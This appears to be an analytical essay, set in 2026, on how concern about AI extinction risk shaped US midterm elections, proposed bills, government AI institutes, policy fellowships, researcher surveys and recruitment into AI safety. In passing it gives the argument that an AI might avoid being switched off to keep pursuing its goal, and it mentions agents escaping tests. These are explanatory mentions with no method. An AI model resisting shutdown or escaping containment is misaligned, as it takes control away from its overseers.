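Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and AI was an issue in many races. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports an NBC exit poll in which two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. Neither question was about extinction, and the first combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of electricity bills. Voters also approved more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes several winners who had campaigned on data centres.

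Two funding networks fought over AI regulation. Public First, which is unrelated to the London polling firm of the same name, wants stricter rules and gets part of its money from Anthropic. Leading the Future wants lighter rules, and its backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter AI regulation | Light federal regulation |
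| Spending on the midterms | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%), with two races uncalled |

The success rates are weak evidence of which message voters preferred. Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats, some with hardly any record on AI, and Miller and colleagues write that both groups largely stopped supporting candidates directly in the general elections. The clearest contest between them was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Bores lost despite Public First's larger spending. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who also wrote state AI laws, were elected to the House with Public First's help.

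Democrats prepared a large number of bills for January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Those on the most advanced models range from reporting rules to outright bans:

- The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte, would require independent audits and incident reports, and would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". It has 11 co-sponsors from both parties.
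- The AI Kill Switch Act, planned by the Democrat Ted Lieu, would make companies keep the ability to shut their systems down.
- Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would set up a process for testing models, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the home of the existing American institute.
- The Human Control Over AI Act, planned by Ro Khanna, would prohibit models that can improve themselves until safeguards are in place.

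Obernolte's bill is probably more likely to pass than the Sanders ban, because it has Republican support and gives officials an emergency power instead of stopping development immediately. But most bills need 60 Senate votes, and Trump can veto them. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* reports that in early December there was no consensus on which ideas would go into a final law or whether federal rules should override those of the states.

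Extinction is also only one of the public's concerns about AI. In *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026), Sanders listed the public's concerns as jobs, privacy, children's mental health and democracy, and brought up superintelligence separately. Congress could therefore respond to voters by passing a good deal of AI law without doing much about loss of control.

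### How many officials share the concern

There is very little systematic evidence on what officials think about extinction. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023, found only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI. That study surveyed 690 local officials, mostly about uses such as driverless vehicles and automated surgery.

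The broadest evidence on Congress comes from *What Washington Says About AGI*, a forum post from around the start of 2026 that used one language model to search for every member's public remarks on AI and another to score them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work about as well as people. The search found no substantial quotes from 151 members. About 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously, and the post names 21.

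Seven of the 21 worried only or mainly about losing a race to China. That leaves 14, under 3% of Congress, who also showed some concern about safety: nine Democrats, four Republicans and Sanders. Three of the most engaged, Bill Foster, Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, have some technical training.

The author calls the scores noisy, and the count predates the summer's incidents. It also reflects members' public statements, which may differ from what they believe or how they vote. Some could have been worried and kept quiet because they did not think the subject would win them votes. But even if 14 is a large undercount, most of Congress would still be outside the group.

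National security specialists are much more worried. Between April and July 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 of them for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, with support from the Future of Life Institute. About 87% worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 15% to 75%. The think tank's announcement, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, misstates this as 33% of respondents expecting it to happen.

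Their estimates for catastrophe were far lower. Only 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a disaster killing ten million people or more by 2050, so the median estimate was below 5%. Most must therefore think that people could lose control of AI without mass deaths. They also disagreed about how much risk is tolerable. Among those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. That figure includes people who put the risk exactly at their limit, so it doesn't establish the claim in the report's discussion that most think the risk "already" exceeds their limit.

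These respondents aren't typical officials. More than 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and people who find AI alarming may be more willing to answer over 70 questions about it. The size of the sample doesn't guard against bias, although the foreword suggests it does. The sample also includes few legislators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* puts the share who had worked in or for Congress, including staff, at 17%, or about 19 people.

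### Officials who reject the warnings or fear losing to China

Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and blamed "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". In his view, AI needs no guardrail except a strong and clever president. This amounts to denying that Congress has a problem to solve, and he gave no technical reason for his position.

Speaker Johnson made a more careful case, telling CNN that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States, which would threaten every American (NPR, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, 2026). He supports guardrails but thinks companies should police safety themselves. The Pentagon was blunter about the need for speed in a January 2026 strategy: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

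Someone can accept that AI is very dangerous and still agree with Johnson, depending on which danger they think is greater. Staying ahead offers some protection if the main threat is a hostile government using AI, but it matters much less which country builds AI first if the main threat is a system that nobody can control. The national security specialists gave Johnson some support, since 72% put misuse by adversaries among their top three threats and only 39% chose people gradually ceding control to AI. But they also leaned towards caution when asked to balance speed against safety, so worrying about China doesn't have to lead to his conclusion.

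Some people who want AI restrained also suspect the companies' motives. Bannon accused them of using the crisis to create "a moat, a cartel", meaning rules that established firms could afford and newcomers couldn't. Because Anthropic has put money into the midterms, it is fair to ask whether any particular bill would do this. The suspicion is a less convincing objection to the Sanders ban, which would stop Anthropic's most advanced work along with everyone else's.

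### Government institutes as employers

The AI Security Institute is the clearest case of concern leading to jobs. Hogarth wrote in 2023 that when he took over the taskforce, his department had one full-time researcher working on the most advanced AI. By 2025 the institute said it had more than 100 technical staff, with a budget of around £66 million a year. The whole AI safety field had just over a thousand people that year, so one government decision may account for close to a tenth of it, depending on who is counted.

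The institute pays its technical staff more than most civil servants earn so that it can compete for researchers. In 2025 it advertised salaries of about £65,000 to £145,000, depending on seniority, which is still well below what leading AI companies pay. It has recruited from those companies and from universities. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI.

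The institute's headcount doesn't show how many people entered the field, because the institute has hired both newcomers and people who already worked in it. A software engineer who joins from a bank is a new entrant. Irving and Leung already worked on AI safety or governance, so their moves filled government posts but added no one to the field, unless their old employers replaced them with newcomers.

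The American institute began with much less, about $10 million for its first full year. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became its head of AI safety in 2024, after press reports that some staff at its parent agency objected to his links with effective altruism. The bills before the new Congress could change the institute's size. Warner's would give its parent agency more testing work, Obernolte's would create work for independent auditors, and Sanders's would need a department of specialists.

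### Policy fellowships and the dispute over funded staff

Policy fellowships put specialists into government without waiting for a new law or budget. A non-profit selects people with technical or policy knowledge, trains them and pays them, usually with money from foundations. A congressional office or federal agency then interviews and hosts them. For about a year they write briefings, prepare questions for hearings and help draft bills, and some get permanent jobs afterwards. Offices have good reason to accept fellows because they gain an expert at little or no cost.

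The main programmes differ in where they place people:

| Programme | What fellows do |
|---|---|
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Work in federal agencies, congressional offices or think tanks |
| TechCongress | Work for members or committees of Congress; the programme has placed over 100 people since 2016 |
| RAND | Research technology and security policy at the think tank, which advises government |
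| GovAI (Centre for the Governance of AI) | Spend about three months on a research project, before applying for jobs in government, think tanks or companies |

These programmes are small, but few people in Washington write AI policy, so one fellow working for the relevant committee can influence a bill more than thousands of worried voters can. This is why critics object to how funders pay for the programmes.

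In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was paying for Horizon fellows in the Defense, Homeland Security and State Departments and on two congressional committees central to AI. Critics in the article argued that fellows whose funder worries about extinction might draw Congress away from present harms such as discrimination. They also argued that the fellows might favour licensing rules that suit the leading AI companies, with which the funder had personal and financial ties. Bordelon later reported that RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI.

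Horizon replies that it is non-partisan, takes no positions on policy and doesn't direct its fellows, who answer to the offices where they work. RAND likewise says that donors don't determine its findings. These replies address the charge that funders give orders, but a funder doesn't need to do that if the people it pays for already agree with it. Applicants who choose to spend a year on AI policy are probably more worried about AI than the average congressional aide, even if interviewers don't ask them about extinction.

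In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other technology companies were also helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Removing only the fellows funded by foundations worried about extinction would therefore have left companies with more of the influence. Congress had its own expert advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment until it stopped funding that office in 1995. Since then, individual members have relied heavily on specialists paid by someone else.

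## How concern spread among AI researchers and company staff

An AI researcher who becomes worried about extinction can act on that worry much sooner than a voter or a congressional aide. She already knows how to train and test models, so she may only have to choose a different project or ask for a transfer. She also knows of jobs she could do, and employers are more likely to hire her than someone who needs years of training.

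Such researchers also outnumber the people working in AI safety. For its latest survey, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. If 1% of them moved into AI safety, that would add about 200 people, equal to nearly a fifth of the number who worked in the field in 2025.

### Surveys of published researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. It writes to every author it can find from the chosen venues, pays people to take part, and says in its invitation only that the survey is about the future of AI progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds and compares them with 2016. The fourth round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish the results until September 2026, during the public alarm. Portfolio's *Nem csak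 a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives the main results of that round.

The most quoted question is how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

| Round | Responses | Response rate | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | Not asked (5% for "extremely bad" outcomes) |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 5% |
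| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| December 2024 | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | 10% | 10% |

The median doubled from 5% to 10% between the last two rounds, but researchers' views probably changed much less. The share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so few choose anything between 5% and 10%, and a small shift in views was enough to double the median.

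There is also no sign that the warnings of spring 2023 frightened researchers. Everyone in the survey split 100% probability among five possible long-run results of machines that outperform people at every task. The share who gave at least 10% to "extremely bad" results, such as extinction, fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and the average probability given to such results fell from 14% to 9%. The 2022 sample was small and came from two conferences instead of six venues, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the added venues gave similar answers.

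Support for safety research rose a great deal, but mostly before ChatGPT's release. The share of respondents who wanted society to give safety research more priority went from 49% in 2016 to 68% in the summer of 2022, then to 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. News coverage after the release can't have caused the increase between 2016 and 2022.

Researchers can also want more safety research without wanting to do it themselves. In 2023 the survey summarised an argument by Stuart Russell that an advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want, and 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But they didn't generally think working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI, and 57% thought it was harder. A researcher with these views could be quite worried and still have no reason to change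 her own work.

Researchers' main worries resemble the public's. In the 2024 round, 83% said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% and 43% said the same of two scenarios involving powerful AI with badly set goals or an AI-caused catastrophe. Portfolio also cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question.

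### Criticisms of the surveys

The answers depend on the question's wording. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. The median was 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, 5% for the version limited to the next 100 years, and 10% for the version in which people's inability to control AI causes the outcome. The last median should not be higher than the first, because it covers only some of the same cases. This looks like the conjunction fallacy that YouGov found in the public's answers about nuclear weapons.

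Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responds to the main criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. One is that people who aren't used to thinking in probabilities write 5% when they mean something tiny. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, one group gave estimates of extinction nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and answering in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone whose real guess was one in a million would have entered 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a fair point about what respondents meant, but it doesn't show which way of asking produces better estimates.

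Critics also suspect that worried researchers are more likely to respond. Grace's best evidence against this is that 2023 respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so committed safety researchers can't account for that figure. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit in annoyance at the questions on extinction. But most people invited didn't respond, and neither finding shows what they think. An estimate from someone who has hardly considered the subject also isn't worth much as a forecast. The response rate then fell to 10% in 2024. Grace cites an analysis suggesting that this is about normal for such a long mailing list, but a sample with a normal response rate can still be biased.

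Grace also points out that the questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, and some respondents wrote that they had outcomes other than extinction in mind. Their answers therefore don't support a headline that researchers see a 10% chance of human extinction. When Karger and colleagues asked in 2022 about extinction alone by 2100, the median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events.

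The survey's most serious gap for understanding recruitment is that it probably includes too few staff from leading AI companies. AI Impacts invites people who have published at certain venues, and these companies publish there less than they used to. The survey also took place 19 months before the break-ins of summer 2026.

The newest survey is much smaller. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, describes an online poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. In the poll, 30% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% somewhat plausible. Nearly 40% wanted slower development of the most advanced systems. In the AI Impacts survey of 2024, 34% preferred slower progress and another 34% faster, but the two surveys' questions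 and samples differ too much to show whether opinion changed.

People who already work on AI safety are considerably more worried. In February 2026, the median estimate among 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk was a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. This is consistent with worried people choosing this work, though colleagues may also make each other more worried.

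### Safety papers at machine-learning conferences

Research papers give some idea of whether researchers have changed what they work on. For a count published in 2026, a language model sorted all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
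| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (before NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The model sorted each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety (work on frontier systems and misalignment); truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects. Interpretability was the largest, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298), red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses (286), and safeguards (199). Only 34 papers were about AI systems that scheme or deceive, and nine were about controlling a system that might be working against its operators.

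Relabelling could inflate this growth. A student who found a way in 2019 to stop small changes to a photograph from fooling an image classifier would have called her work robustness. If she applied the same method to a chatbot in 2025, she might open her abstract with a sentence about the safe deployment of advanced AI. The language model would probably classify only the second paper as safety research, even though her skills and interests had barely changed. Using the same model and instructions for every year keeps the standard fixed, but authors can still change how they describe their work. A good check would be to give the model only the methods and results, without the authors' stated reasons for the research, and see how much of the growth remained.

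Relabelling in the subjects where it is most likely can't explain the whole rise. If we remove interpretability, robustness, red-teaming and safeguards, 888 papers remain. At most 215 of these can date from before 2024, because we counted only 215 safety papers of any kind in those years. At least 673 are therefore from 2024 or later, which is 2.0% of the papers accepted in that period. All safety subjects together made up 0.9% before 2024, so the share at least doubled even on this strict comparison. But about half of the remaining papers concern alignment training, which companies also use to make chatbots more helpful. Without those papers, too few would be left to be sure of any rise.

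The number of safety papers grew by the largest percentage between 2023 and 2024. Researchers probably wrote most of the 2024 papers in the year or so after the extinction statement, so public concern may have influenced their choice of subject. Once hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots, researchers would also have had a new reason to study them, whether or not they feared extinction.

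Much of this work comes from outside the established field. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation, fellowship or funder. By 2026 the figure was 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available. The count misses some links, perhaps a tenth of those to organisations, but too few to change the overall pattern. Many of the other authors are presumably university researchers and students who took up a safety topic without changing jobs. They add to safety research, but a student who has written one paper on jailbreaks hasn't necessarily taken a paid job in AI safety.

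### Researchers who reject the concern

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is the best-known AI researcher to dismiss the risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts his view that the probability of catastrophe is effectively zero with computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99%. LeCun argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, which evolution gave people and other animals. He also argues that engineers will build limits into AI systems, just as they made jet engines reliable, and he thinks today's language models can't lead to human-level intelligence.

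Those who fear extinction reply that an AI wouldn't need a desire to dominate. A system with almost any goal could have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't achieve the goal once it was off. The disagreement is largely about whether engineers can reliably choose an AI system's goals, and LeCun is more confident than Yudkowsky or Hubinger that they can.

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because businesses and governments take a long time to reorganise around a new tool. That would give people time to notice failures and correct them. The argument is strongest for AI in hospitals or courts and weaker for AI that companies use internally to build better AI, since a company can adopt its own tools almost at once.

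Other researchers think there is too little evidence. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a survey by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Some called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and others said that nobody knows enough to give a number. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put the risk of extinction or permanent loss of control by 2050 at 60–80%. Because the 50 experts were hand-picked, the survey can't show which view is more common, but the range of answers shows that technical expertise doesn't settle the question.

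In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% of researchers also said that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. This seems inconsistent with the respondents' own median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment. Respondents weren't told whose concerns to consider, so they may have been thinking of people who fear that a chatbot will become conscious and hate them.

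Some AI experts might also misunderstand AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that many experts highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. Some of them might become concerned if they read more. Others may have read little because they found the idea implausible from the start, and researchers can't distinguish the two groups with a survey taken at one time.

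### Staff speak out in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 people, including researchers and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* at its launch. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* later put the number at over 1,250 and reported that the signatories had "begged the US government to slow down AI development". The passage it quotes is more cautious, saying that the world "may need the option to buy time" and lacks the technical and governance tools to set the pace of AI development deliberately. Someone could sign that while wanting their own company to continue developing AI as fast as it can for now.

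This caution probably helped the letter attract people who build the most advanced systems. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist, warned that AI was advancing "at a rate that our society might not be ready for". The signatures are good evidence that concern about the pace of AI extended well beyond safety teams. They are weaker evidence of concern about extinction, and signing a letter with a thousand colleagues doesn't commit anyone to changing their work.

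Jacob Coxon, who was 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He complained that many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic understood it well, he wrote, but "are locked in a race to get there first". He also said that executives who sounded measured in the press told colleagues in private that they were afraid.

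Several well-known researchers supported Coxon. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, called him "right", according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, but said the risk from present models was low. The summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) shortens his period to "this decade", which would leave only a few years.

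Other current and former company researchers have also given estimates. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several of them, along with the conditions attached to each.

| Researcher | Estimate | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Next decade | None stated |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | None stated | None stated |
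| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | None stated | None stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (as reported) | 70% | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

The differences between these estimates are hard to interpret. Williams's figure assumes that nobody intervenes, so he may think the overall risk is much lower if he expects governments to act. Irving may be thinking of a longer period than Hubinger. All four consider the risk far too high to accept. Nanda called his own figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

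Nanda and Irving gave their estimates in video interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. The Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from SMARTmania, says that Palisade recorded interviews with 22 current and former employees of leading AI companies and had published 12 of them. Palisade acknowledges that the interviewees aren't representative, because it found them through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety teams were over-represented.

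In September, concern seems to have spread mainly from staff to the public. Coxon's post appeared before that month's polls, and by his account his colleagues had been privately afraid for some time. Public attention may still have made it easier for others to follow him, because criticising an employer is less risky when famous colleagues are already doing so.

### Staying, leaving and what leavers do next

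Staff who agree about the danger still disagree about whether to stay. Nanda told Palisade he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that no single company or country could solve the problem. That could be a reason to stay, since a company that loses its most worried employees will still face the same competitors. Irving thinks companies rely on this argument too much and could stop without waiting for one another.

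People who have left over safety have often continued to work on it elsewhere:

| Person | Left | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei and several colleagues | OpenAI, 2020–21 | Founded Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, 2021 | Founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and later joined the US government's AI institute |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, 2024 | Joined Anthropic |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, 2024 | Founded the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* |
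| Jeffrey Ladish | Anthropic | Founded Palisade Research |

Common Dreams reports that Jonathan Richard Schwarz left Google DeepMind after seven years and turned down offers from other AI companies. Cases like his are prominent, and people who leave quietly for an ordinary software job don't make the news.

Like Irving's and Leung's moves into government, most of these moves didn't add anyone to the field, but they did create new organisations, which then hired others. Anthropic is the largest example and the most awkward, since its founders wanted to develop AI more safely but Coxon resigned from it over its part in the race. Coxon would be an addition to the field if he took a safety job, because he worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable.

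A departure can also leave the field with fewer jobs. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike and his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Some of its members moved to other teams.

### Companies as recruiters of safety staff

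AI companies nevertheless remain major employers of safety researchers. Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team said in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, nearly doubling in total. At the three big conferences, Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 safety papers, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51. These figures include papers led by people elsewhere, such as students whom company researchers mentor.

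Companies have their own reasons to hire such people. They need to stop models from helping criminals, satisfy customers and regulators, and keep worried employees from leaving. The companies' motives are therefore hard for outsiders to judge. Mary Phuong, who works at Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers of her Palisade interview to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

A company can also add safety staff by reassigning existing employees. In 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. If all of them counted as AI safety staff, the move would have enlarged the field by up to 15% of its 2025 headcount.

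Most of them probably shouldn't count. Keeping a chatbot online or protecting customers' conversations is useful work, but its purpose isn't to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Security is harder to classify because the same department may do both kinds of work. An engineer who stops criminals or a foreign government from stealing a powerful model, or who prevents agents from escaping a test, is reducing the kind of harm that the field worries about, while a colleague may spend her days stopping payment fraud.

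It would make sense to classify jobs by the harm they are meant to prevent rather than by department name. If a third of the 150 worked mainly on protecting or containing powerful models, Anthropic would have added 50 people to the field without advertising a job. Those 50 might not have been worried about AI at all when their manager told them about the move.

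## What leads people to apply for AI safety work

Most people who enter AI safety work apply for a job in it, though a manager at a company such as Anthropic can also move an engineer into it. People asked in surveys or by programmes what brought them to the field usually name friends, student groups, career sites and forums where people already discuss AI risk. News stories and films probably first interest some people in the field, but no one has published a count of how many readers and viewers later apply.

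### First contact, influence and the last click

People may give different answers about what led them to apply, depending on the question. For example, a software engineer might read in a newspaper about Geoffrey Hinton's resignation in 2023. A year later, a friend takes her to a reading group, where she comes to believe the argument that AI could cause human extinction. In 2026 she sees a fellowship on a job board and applies. If asked where she first heard about AI risk, she would name the newspaper. If asked what influenced her most, she would name her friend or the group. If asked on the application form "How did you hear about us?", she would name the job board.

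An applicant can truthfully name a different source when asked where they first heard about AI safety, what influenced them most, and where they found the job. A funder might therefore pay for press work, reading groups or a better job board depending on which question the survey included. Questions about first contact favour sources with a wide reach, and people have to remember something from years ago. Questions about influence favour friends and long courses, and people may leave out a short article even if they would never have gone to the reading group without it. Questions about where people found the job favour job boards and newsletters, since every applicant has to find the vacancy somewhere. Advertisers call this source the last click, because it is whatever someone used just before acting. Answers to these questions don't show whether the person would have applied anyway.

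In the 2024 Effective Altruism Survey, 15.8% of respondents had first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours, but 59.2% said 80,000 Hours was important for getting them involved. Some of the gap arises because respondents could name only one first contact but chose an average of 3.7 important factors. 80,000 Hours also cites the survey's finding that 34% named it among the largest influences on their ability to do good. Personal connections ranked first on that question.

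### What people say brought them

MATS is a research fellowship in Berkeley and London that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. Before its summer 2023 programme, it asked people filling in an interest form how they had heard of MATS, and 381 answered. *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* uses these answers to support its claim that MATS participants generally come from the AI safety and effective altruism communities. The 381 may include people who filled in the form but never applied.

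MATS also advertised mainly in those communities, through word of mouth, LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum, AI safety Slack groups and specialist job boards. The answers therefore partly reflect where MATS advertised, and they don't show that few people elsewhere would have been interested.

That year MATS did try to reach more people, through a post on Twitter and a mention by Rob Miles, who had been making YouTube videos about AI safety for years. It expected the average applicant to be weaker as a result, but before applications closed it had "yet to see a massive influx" from these sources. One mention is a weak test of whether videos can bring in applicants. MATS also deliberately made entry difficult. It paid much less than its typical participant could earn in an industry internship, set demanding questions about AI safety, and required the knowledge taught in an introductory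 course. Someone who had just seen their first AI safety video was unlikely to be ready to apply. If videos do lead people to MATS, many of them probably take a course first, and may then name the course on the form.

The Effective Altruism Survey covers a longer period. It asks where people first heard of effective altruism, and the answers have changed considerably:

| First heard of effective altruism through | Earlier survey | 2024 |
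|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 39.1% (2014) | Under 10% |
| 80,000 Hours | 3–5% (2014–15) | 15.8% |
| Local or university group | 3% (2015) | About 8% |
| Personal contact | About 22% (2022) | 17.9% |
| Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog | 4.4% (2022) | 8.4% |

Among the people who joined effective altruism most recently, 24.6% first heard of it through 80,000 Hours. LessWrong's share could fall even if it introduced as many people each year as before. The survey is only a rough guide to who applies for AI safety jobs, because effective altruism also includes people who work on global poverty or farm animals and have no interest in AI.

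The survey also sorted 1,196 written answers about how people first encountered effective altruism by whether the movement's outreach had played a part. In 31.2% of cases, someone had actively promoted effective altruism, for example through an advertisement or a talk. Another 24% of people had come across a book or article by someone in the movement without any such promotion. The remaining 44.8% of cases involved no outreach, and included people who had heard about the movement from a friend or read about it in an ordinary newspaper.

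Of the highly engaged respondents, 60.9% said that personal contact had been important for getting involved, compared with 26.5% of the less engaged. The highly engaged are probably more like applicants than the average respondent is. Friends may make people more committed, but committed people also go to more events and make more friends there, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

### People the surveys miss

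Like Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, the Effective Altruism Survey recruits some respondents through the organisations whose influence it measures. In 2024, 18.5% of respondents came to the survey through 80,000 Hours. Excluding them lowers the share who first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours from 15.8% to 11.5%. Excluding people who came through the blog Astral Codex Ten has a proportionally larger effect, lowering that blog's share from 8.4% to 4.6%. The ranking of sources changes little in either case. But these checks can't account for people the survey didn't reach, such as machine-learning engineers who have never read an effective altruism newsletter.

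In 2021, AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, circulated a survey as widely as it could. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, someone who had worked on the survey estimates from the timing of responses that about half came from Rob Miles's YouTube audience. That sample would make YouTube seem far more important in how people find AI safety than the Effective Altruism Survey suggests.

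Hiring data provide some evidence of how many people such surveys miss. 80,000 Hours searches a database of more than 16,000 candidates when employers ask for help with a vacancy. According to De Santis's August 2026 post, *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles*, roughly half the people whom employers eventually hired for these roles were never in the database. A survey of everyone in it would therefore have missed them. They weren't necessarily newcomers, since some may have worked in AI safety for years without giving 80,000 Hours their details.

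The 80,000 Hours job board also accounts for only part of the supply of candidates. In the organization's *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025, 45 employers gave usable answers about where their best candidates came from. About 20.8% of those candidates had applied through the board, which is a large share for one website.

### The "AI 2027" film

80,000 Hours has made the best-documented attempt to reach the general public. In July 2025 it launched a YouTube channel, AI in Context, with a 34-minute film that retells the *AI 2027* scenario. The team wanted a story that people would watch even if they had never heard of the organisation, according to the launch announcement, *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*. The organisation's review of 2023 to mid-2025 lists career changes among the video programme's aims, along with raising the status of certain ideas and motivating people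 to act.

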